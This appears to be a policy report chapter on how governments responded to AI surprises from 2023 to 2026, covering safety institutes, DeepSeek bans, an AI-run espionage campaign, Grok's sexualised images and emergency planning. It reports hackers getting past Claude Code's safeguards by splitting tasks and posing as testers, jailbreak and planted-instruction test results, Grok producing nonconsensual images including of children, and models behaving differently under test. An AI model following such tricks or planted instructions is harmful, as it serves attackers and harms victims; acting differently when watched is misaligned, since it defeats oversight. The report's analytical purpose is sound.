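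AISI cannot demand a model or its weights, set a date for receiving a model, delay a release or force a company to fix a fault that its testers have found. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a question about compulsory testing, the minister Narayan (2025) described the institute's work with developers as voluntary and said it had tested more than 30 models. Companies decide what to share, and accounts differ on how much they tell the institute about their methods. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers received no information about how leading models were trained, but the AI Security Institute, as AISI is now known, claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

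### The American institute

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, a day before the British launch. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024.

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That was 302 days after its founding, longer than the British had taken. The two institutes then tested models together. They found that a version of Claude was better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could routinely get around its safeguards.

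The American institute had far less money than AISI. In May 2026 The New York Times put the American institute's funding for the year at about $10 million. AISI says its budget is £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, nearly nine times as much. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

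Neither institute could compel a company to cooperate. For about a year, though, Biden's executive order let the Commerce Department require companies to report to it, a power the British government lacked. In October 2024, Biden directed the US institute to test new frontier models and work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. Kelly left in February 2025, the month after President Trump took office.

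In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued the voluntary testing of American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and remained AI companies' main government contact for testing. It also began assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. Before April 2026 it still depended on voluntary agreements and a small budget.

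Most of the leading developers are American, which gives CAISI an advantage that Britain cannot match by spending more. If the US government ever insisted on access, it would be more likely to get it than the British government would.

### An improvisation made permanent

The British taskforce is the best example so far of an improvised response that became a standing institution. Italy's order lasted weeks, and Biden's reporting requirement ended when the presidency changed hands. After Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, the new Labour government kept AISI. Its technical staff grew from one researcher in 2023 to more than 100 by 2026.

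The permanent team also made later responses faster. In 2023 and 2024, 238 days passed between a promise of access and an announcement that testing had begun. In April 2026, AISI published findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. These intervals measure different steps, but AISI could hardly have published in six days if it had still been recruiting testers and arguing about logs.

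Other governments followed Britain's example. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more institutes set up in two years and judges that only Britain's is well resourced. A government can announce an institute quickly, but a small one without computing power or access will still need help the next time AI advances suddenly.

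AISI is less permanent than it looks, because ministers created it through a policy paper and no act of Parliament protects it. Labour came to power promising binding rules for the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the new government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. By early 2025 critics feared that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Clark (2025) still promised legislation that July in a ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. AISI had no regulatory power in May 2026.

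Even that statute might have changed little for companies, since ministers said they wanted to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with them. A law can make an institute harder to abolish without giving it any power over developers. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, wanted AISI to become an independent technical body and argued against making it a regulator. That position is reasonable, because engineers may speak less openly to a body that can fine their employer. But Parliament could require companies to provide access and have another body punish those that refuse.

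AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill also affects how it behaves. After the dispute over model weights, officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. Irving told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. AISI often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Those can be good reasons, since publishing working attacks would help attackers. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many of its warnings led to fixes, and AISI has a reason not to complain because it needs the companies to keep giving it access.

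The institute's remit has also changed. At its launch, ministers promised that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth said the focus had always been on security, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that AISI had invited grant applications on societal problems, including biased AI in transport and emergency services.

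The cut was narrower than the new name suggests. AISI still studies how chatbots influence people's opinions, how society can withstand AI's effects, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether AI could help someone make weapons. The narrower remit may even help when AI suddenly gets better at hacking or biology, because specialists can concentrate on the risks that would need the fastest response. Someone who worries about a welfare office using a biased model has more reason to object. When the government announced the change, it had not told Fortune who would take over the work on bias.

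## DeepSeek, AI-run espionage and Grok's images, 2025 to early 2026

The British and American institutes could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed, and most of the developers that had agreed were American. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model of that type at a fraction of the price. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could download and run the model without the company's help. Within a week, DeepSeek's free chatbot app was the most downloaded on Apple's American store.

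The app and the model raised different problems. The app sent users' questions to a Chinese company that kept its data in China. The model was a sign that Chinese developers were closer behind American ones than many officials had thought, and no government could recall its weights, which people around the world had already copied. Four governments restricted the app within 26 days, but US government testers did not publish an assessment of the model until the autumn.

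### Restrictions in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea

| Government | Date in 2025 | Days from R1's release | Existing power | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | 10 | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Processing the data of people in Italy |
| Taiwan | 31 January | 11 | 2019 rules on products that endanger cybersecurity | Use by public bodies and critical infrastructure |
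| Australia | 4 February | 15 | Home Affairs secretary's power to issue security directions | Use on government systems and devices |
| South Korea | 15 February | 26 | Privacy law, through a recommendation | New downloads of the app |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to two DeepSeek companies on 28 January 2025. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). Officials found that the app had gone but that the website still worked for registered users. On 30 January the authority's board ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It used the same article of the GDPR as in its 2023 ChatGPT order, but called the limitation on processing "definitive".

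The board could establish most of the grounds for its order from DeepSeek's website and reply. The privacy policy existed only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data. DeepSeek stored the data in China, had appointed no representative in the EU and had not answered the authority's main questions. The board dated the privacy policy to December 2025, ten months after its order, presumably a slip made in haste.

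Because DeepSeek had no main establishment in the EU, the Garante did not have to hand the case to another country's regulator, as it later had to with OpenAI. But it had very little leverage. OpenAI had wanted to return to Italy and offered a meeting within days, whereas DeepSeek said it had never operated there. Violating the order could bring fines and criminal penalties, but these are hard to enforce against companies whose offices and data are in China.

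Taiwan and Australia restricted only what public bodies could use, so they did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. The Star's *Taiwan bans government agencies from using DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators on 31 January not to use DeepSeek. The ministry relied on 2019 rules that already restricted government agencies, public schools and state-owned companies in using products considered a danger to national cybersecurity. The ministry's *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* justifies the ban on the grounds that DeepSeek is a Chinese product and that data might leak across borders, which officials could conclude without testing the model.

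In Australia, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs can issue security directions that every government body must follow. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, Stephanie Foster, then secretary, banned DeepSeek on the advice of intelligence agencies, citing its extensive data collection and the risk that a foreign government could demand the data. The Australian Department of Home Affairs (2025) lists a similar direction against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky 17 days later. Foster therefore had little to improvise, because she handled DeepSeek through a routine procedure for suspect foreign software.

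South Korea's privacy regulator negotiated with DeepSeek, first writing to the company in late January. The regulator's own analysis found that the app sent user information to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025). The regulator then recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while making improvements. DeepSeek agreed, and downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator believed this was the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service, although the company had told the Garante more than two weeks earlier that it had withdrawn its Italian app.

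In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had been sending Korean users' prompts to Volcano, a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The regulator replied that Volcano did not need the prompts, and confirmed that DeepSeek had blocked the transfers since 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension, when DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy in Korean, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. South Korea was the slowest of the four to restrict the app but obtained the clearest change in how DeepSeek handled people's data.

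### The American evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. The lack of a public instruction to do the work explains the delay better than a lack of access, because DeepSeek had put the weights online. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the evaluation as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House had published 69 days earlier, on 23 July. In the six months before the plan, CAISI had lost its director and changed its name and mission.

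CAISI tested R1 and two newer DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's safeguards were also much weaker. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulations, agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow planted malicious instructions, for example by sending phishing emails or handing over login details.

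These measurements could help a company choose a model, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". The following year, his department nevertheless published a result that favoured DeepSeek, at least on price. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's newer model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven sets of tasks.

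CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It found the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so developers could not have prepared for them. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On a private test that CAISI had built, they scored 44% and 60% respectively. In early 2025 no government could publish that kind of independent check within weeks of a foreign release.

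### What blocking an app achieves

Blocking DeepSeek's app or website stops people from sending their data to the company, which was the harm the Italian and Korean regulators had identified. For most people a block was enough. The full R1 has 671 billion weights and needs several expensive chips, so few people could run it at home, although DeepSeek also released smaller versions that work on a laptop.

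A block does not change what the model can do. A company can download the weights and run them on rented computers, as CAISI did with V4 Pro, without sending anything to DeepSeek. That removes the privacy problem, but the company still gets a model with weak safeguards. Despite the restrictions, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

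Users may not know that they are relying on DeepSeek. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates warned that American companies were tempted to build it into their software. He cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet, perhaps because of its training data. He proposed that suppliers list the AI models inside their products and where those models came from (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). For an open model, this would probably do more than blocking the app, because buyers could then refuse products that contain it.

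### Anthropic's disclosure of an AI-run espionage campaign

The same hearing covered a more urgent subject, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported on 13 November 2025. The company said that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to carry out much of the campaign, and that it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

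Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each operation. They got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the operation into tasks that looked harmless and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic predicted that such attacks would become more effective.

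Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, about two weeks after the hackers' first confirmed attack. It spent ten days investigating, closing accounts and warning affected organisations, and published its findings roughly 59 days after detection. Some delay was reasonable, since victims needed time to secure their systems before the hackers learned what Anthropic knew, but Anthropic did not explain the other seven weeks or so.

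Outsiders cannot calculate how quickly the US government responded, because the date it learned of the campaign is not public. Anthropic said only that it had "coordinated with authorities" during the ten days, and did not name them. On 2 December, Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst asked the National Cyber Director when Anthropic had told that office, or any agency it works with, about the campaign, which agencies were responding, and whether the hackers had targeted any part of the US government (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). They asked for answers by 9 January 2026, almost four months after the campaign was detected.

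The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 26 November, 13 days after the announcement, asking him to testify. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, appeared instead on 17 December. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security the committee should thank for working with the company. Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. Another member asked what the department and its cyber agency, CISA, could see of such incidents, and Graham did not know. His job is research, not liaison with agencies, so Anthropic may have told them without his knowledge. But three months after the detection, the committee that oversees CISA still could not establish in public whether the agency had been involved.

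Congress also relied heavily on Anthropic for its facts. Eleven of the twelve footnotes in the committee's letter cite the company's report. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner described the campaign as an attack on American organisations, but Graham's written statement referred to foreign governments and global companies. A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic had to correct a claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. CyberScoop reported that outside experts questioned how much the hackers had left to the AI and wanted more technical detail. An agency with access to the company's logs could have answered their questions.

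By the end of 2025, the known congressional response consisted of two letters and one hearing. Members and witnesses called for a long renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 January 2026. The act protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats. Renewal would make it safer for AI developers to warn the government but would not require them to do so. Graham wanted faster channels between AI companies and the government, like those that already exist for critical infrastructure.

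### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results in public replies, and some of the images showed children. Elon Musk's company xAI had developed Grok and owned X. Officials knew that AI could do this, because software that could "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, but they had not prepared for a major social network to offer it to anyone, free and in public.

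| Date in January 2026 | Step | Days before X's wider restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India gives X 72 hours to report what it has done | 12 |
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation | 9 |
| 8 | European Commission orders X to keep documents about Grok | 6 |
| 9 | X limits image requests in replies to paying subscribers | 5 |
| 10 | Indonesia temporarily blocks Grok | 4 |
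| 11 | Malaysia temporarily blocks Grok | 3 |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 2 |
| 14 | X announces a wider restriction covering all users | 0 |
| 26 | European Commission opens formal proceedings | −12 |

India's notice was the earliest of these steps. The country's information technology law protects a platform from liability for what its users post if the platform takes certain precautions. The ministry warned X that it could lose this protection, and later extended the deadline to 7 January. Officials can send a deadline notice quickly because they don't have to prove anything before demanding an answer and threatening consequences for ignoring them.

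Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok. Both countries have strict laws on obscene material online and regulators that routinely block websites. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X notices on 3 and 8 January, and complained that the company's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. People could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X described new safeguards to them.

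Ofcom and the Commission took longer because they had to build cases they could defend in court. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service. It questioned X first and opened its investigation a week later. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It mainly wanted to establish whether X had done this before adding Grok's image features. That required internal documents, so the order of 8 January to preserve them was a sensible early step.

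On 9 January X stopped non-paying users from asking Grok for images in public replies, though they could still make them in Grok's separate app. On 14 January it said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs for any user to show real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

India's notice, Ofcom's questions and the Commission's document order came before both of X's changes. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia and Ofcom's formal investigation came between the two, so they cannot explain the first change unless X expected them. The Commission's formal proceedings followed both.

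This order of events does not show which measure worked, or whether any did. X faced at least six official steps in the twelve days before its wider restriction, and California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day as the restriction. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and removal might have hurt the company far more than losing access to Malaysia. X may also have been responding to bad publicity or worried advertisers. Internal messages could settle the question. The best public evidence is that X tied part of its restriction to places where the images were illegal. This suggests that the law influenced what X changed, even if no single regulator can claim credit.

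Blocking Grok gave regulators leverage that blocking DeepSeek could not, because Grok's image tool ran on xAI's computers and the company could change it for everyone at once. If xAI had published the tool's weights, people could have kept making the images on their own machines, whatever X agreed to.

### Where the law already named the harm

Regulators moved fastest when an existing law described the harm. India and Malaysia had laws against obscene images, Italy had rules on personal data, and Taiwan had a procedure for risky foreign products. Officials could check what they saw against these rules without having to understand how the models worked or how capable they were.

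Governments were much slower to respond to the parts of each surprise that were new. No law dealt with a cheap foreign model that almost matched the American ones, so CAISI published nothing on it until the president's plan required it. Hacking was already a crime, but it was the hackers who had committed it, and lawmakers were left asking when the developer of the AI the hackers used had told the government. The Online Safety Act covers images that people share on a social network, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app because of the way the Act treats chatbots.

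The British Parliament had voted in June 2025 to make it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force when the Grok images spread. On 12 January 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall promised to do so. The offence took effect on 6 February, more than three weeks after X announced its wider restriction.

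## What emergency planners had proposed before April 2026

Emergency planners try to avoid delays like the one over Britain's offence on intimate images by settling in advance who will warn officials, who will decide and what the law lets them order. From 2024 researchers in the United States and Britain began working out what this would require for AI, while Chinese authorities added AI to their existing emergency system.

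### Three invented emergencies in Washington

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical emergencies and examines how the US government would learn of each and what it could do about it.

| Scenario | What happens | Who could warn the government |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A company lets an AI system automate its research, which speeds up tenfold until staff can no longer follow it | Worried employees, or government testers if the company gives them access |
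| Stolen weights | A foreign power, probably helped by an insider, takes the weights of a model whose developer wanted to pause for safety work | Intelligence agencies that notice the plan beforehand |
| Biological weapons | A company publishes a model's weights, and within months users find a cheap way round its safeguards | Employees who had doubted the safeguards |

In the first and third scenarios, employees see the danger well before any official does. In the first scenario, some of them want to warn the government but do not know whom to contact.

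When the paper appeared, the reporting duty in Biden's executive order was still in force, but it did not require companies to run safety tests or to report a dangerous skill that their staff had noticed outside a formal test. The duty ended with the order six months later. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends replacing it with a legal duty to notify a government agency of an incident within 24 hours. That duty would apply only after a model's public release, so it would come too late for a dangerous skill discovered in the laboratory.

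A warning can also stall inside the government. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who does not know where to send one, and a senior official who does not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. The congressional hearing on Anthropic's espionage report, 17 months later, showed that it was still unclear where such warnings should go.

Several of the ten proposed remedies would be cheap. Officials could interview researchers at the three to five leading developers every month, and an existing hotline, such as the FBI's or CISA's, could hire people who can recognise an AI emergency. A new preparedness office would write plans containing flowcharts and contact details for AI developers and the companies that rent out computing power. Regular drills would test these plans. The most intrusive remedy would place government inspectors inside AI companies, as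 the US nuclear regulator does at power plants.

The scenarios rest on debatable assumptions, including that AI could rapidly accelerate AI research and that developers might fail to control a system's goals. Someone who rejects both would still have reason to want the hotline, because the biological weapons scenario doesn't depend on either assumption.

The planned response is the weakest part of the proposal. In the loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the system's development, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours. None of their ten remedies would give officials the legal power to order the halt.

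### Emergency powers for Britain

Legal powers were central to *Preparing for AI security incidents*, a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might need to act within hours but would be relying on laws 20 or 50 years old, written for other technologies. He said they might use the powers available to them and find that nothing happened.

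Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the powers that CLTR wanted in the government's promised AI bill. Ministers would be able to demand information from AI companies during a crisis, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. CLTR based its framework on Britain's approach to biological security, in which the government tries to anticipate and prevent threats as well as respond to them. Leading AI companies would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

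CLTR made 34 proposals, which it hoped would be easier to pass than rules for the models themselves. TIME contrasted the approach with the EU's AI Act, which the Trump administration and many technology companies disliked. Shaffer Shane accepted that with this approach the public would probably have access to more dangerous models than CLTR would like, and the government would have to prepare for the consequences.

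The power to demand information looks the most useful of the three, because ministers could use it before they knew what else to do. A power to restrict access would have worked on Grok but not on downloaded copies of DeepSeek's weights. A British order also could not stop someone abroad from using an American model to attack a British hospital.

When CLTR published its report, ministers had not yet announced the bill's scope or a date for consulting on it. Mengesha and colleagues later pointed out that Britain's risk register also treated AI as a chronic risk that builds up over time rather than a possible sudden emergency.

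### Deciding that control has been lost

Loss of control over an AI is harder for officials to recognise than the start of a flood. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The study found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

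Most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Waiting for certainty is dangerous because containment may fail once an AI system controls significant resources. But if the threshold were very low, officials would call emergency meetings about every strange test result. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

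Other groups worked on parts of this problem. In October 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and three RAND colleagues published an outline for planning a response to a loss of control over AI. Mengesha and colleagues say it covers this one kind of emergency in depth. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposed monitoring for warning signs so that companies and policymakers could prepare to intervene.

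In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, suggested that an organisation write a short-term containment plan before it starts using an AI system, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The plan would set out what to do with the system while engineers investigate. This is a sensible approach, but it works best for an organisation that can switch off its own system. A government dealing with a company's model would still need the company's cooperation or a legal power.

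### Exercises

In June 2024, CISA ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies talked through their response at a Microsoft office in Virginia. A second exercise that September simulated an AI-related cyber incident in the financial sector.

The main published result was CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025, which explains what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about an incident and how it will use the information. The playbook mainly covers weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them, so it was of limited help when the problem was a new model's own hacking skill.

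RAND's exercises dealt with higher-level decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and had to recommend a US response. One of the three priorities from the exercise was to write a response plan before the crisis. Four runs of one scenario cannot predict how a real cabinet would behave, but players can learn from them which decisions they would want to practice beforehand.

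### China's listed hazard

Chinese authorities began with their general emergency system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

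Grundy and Sadler foresaw that Australian departments might first have to agree on what kind of emergency they were facing. Listing the hazard should spare Chinese officials that argument, but the listing contains no instructions for dealing with a particular model. Most of the practical detail is in other documents, some of which are voluntary for companies.

| Document | Latest version | Status | Main content |
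|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Providers of public services that could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release |
| Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding | New wording on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight |
| Basic security standard for generative AI | April 2025 | Recommended | Test criteria for 31 kinds of risk, and rapid-response procedures |
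| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2025 | Guidance | Covers AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, among other risks |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Guidance | Ten types of incident, four levels of severity and steps for each phase of a response |

The emergency guidelines apply China's four phases to AI companies. They advise a company to invest in preparedness during the prevention phase and to monitor its model's inputs and outputs, preferably automatically, during the warning phase. The company should then act quickly on any incident and review its own response during recovery. The guidelines are more specific than anything CLTR found in Britain, but they are only advisory.

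The binding assessment gives Chinese regulators a legal right to insist on checks before a public release, which Britain's AISI lacks. But its criteria include whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that the country's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and recommends compulsory tests for catastrophic risks. The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public, so a company that kept a powerful model to itself could avoid the assessment.

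Chinese researchers were already finding capabilities that such tests might detect. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute rated two of 15 code-writing models as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not published the results.

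### Lessons from a banking crisis, a cyberattack and a pandemic

None of these plans had been tested in a real AI emergency, so Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* drew on evidence from other fields. The London think tank published the paper in March 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

When the financial crisis of 2007–08 began, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff, data and emergency powers to lend to banks and guarantee deposits without first setting up a new authority. The crisis also hit all the major economies at once, which gave governments a reason to cooperate. They made the G20 their main economic forum and turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board.

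The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was faster, infecting more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The malicious software locked files and displayed a demand for payment. It disrupted over a third of England's hospital and health service trusts, and some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the first response, sharing much of their information through informal contacts. By evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. The informal network worked quickly, but the victims were also lucky that the attack could be stopped so easily.

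During Covid-19, the World Health Organization could declare an emergency but could not make governments follow a common plan. Countries chose very different policies and competed for vaccines. Chatham House calls the global response "reactive improvisation" and says it is the failure AI planners should try hardest to avoid.

Mengesha and colleagues infer from these cases that governments built their response networks during the crises rather than before them. This describes the informal contacts in the WannaCry response better than it describes the central banks. Chatham House itself concludes that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. Three cases cannot prove this, and critics still dispute how well governments handled the financial crisis. The paper also focuses more on the international rules that follow a crisis than on the first few days of a response.

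Chatham House's recommendations nevertheless cover those days. It wants governments to give AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies and to form rapid-response teams with allies. Emergency powers would take effect when an event met conditions set in advance, and courts would limit their use. Governments would also draft international agreements before they needed them. American negotiators did this with an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, and had a draft ready years before countries adopted it in 2016.

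### What governments had adopted by April 2026

The Trump administration had accepted part of the planners' case in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents and an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies and the government could exchange warnings. CISA was to add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies use for cyber incidents. The law firm Spencer Fane describes these measures as entirely voluntary.

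The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called the plan an ambitious foundation that November, but wanted the government to get better at spotting new risks, adapting policy and containing incidents. It also warned that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government already faced obstacles. President Trump did not sign the executive order implementing the plan's security proposals until 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

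Elsewhere, governments had adopted the parts of these proposals that were easiest to agree on. Britain and the United States had institutes that could test models with a developer's consent. California had an incident-reporting law, though it mostly required reports only after harm had occurred. China had its hazard list and guidelines. Britain still had no AI bill, so it lacked the emergency powers that CLTR had proposed including in one.

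The Future Society, a non-profit that works with officials on AI emergencies, points out that the United States also has no federal plan for an AI system crossing a dangerous capability threshold, the event that Wasil and colleagues had worried about most. An American official who learned of such a system in early April 2026 could have asked CAISI to test it if the developer agreed, but would have had to work out who should decide what to do with the results.

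## April 2026: Washington learns of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic briefed several American officials on Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had missed, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

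One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Developers had repaired all of these flaws by the time of the announcement. But they had repaired less than 1% of everything Mythos had found, according to *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

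The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to hack, so an official who watched only for companies building hacking tools would have missed the advance. Engineers with no security training could ask Mythos in the evening to find a software flaw and have a working attack the next morning.

### A release to about 50 organisations

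Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use Mythos to scan their own code and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised to report on the results within 90 days.

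Officials and the company gave different accounts of the decision to withhold the model. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). But Logan Graham, the Anthropic researcher who had testified to Congress in December, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Graham's account fits better with the announcement, in which Anthropic mentioned discussions with US officials but presented the decision as its own.

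Later in April, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor despite the restriction, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. The Trump administration also reportedly asked Anthropic to stop adding organisations temporarily. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, the company announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare among the industries that the first group had barely covered. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme with three levels of access.

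### What officials knew before the announcement

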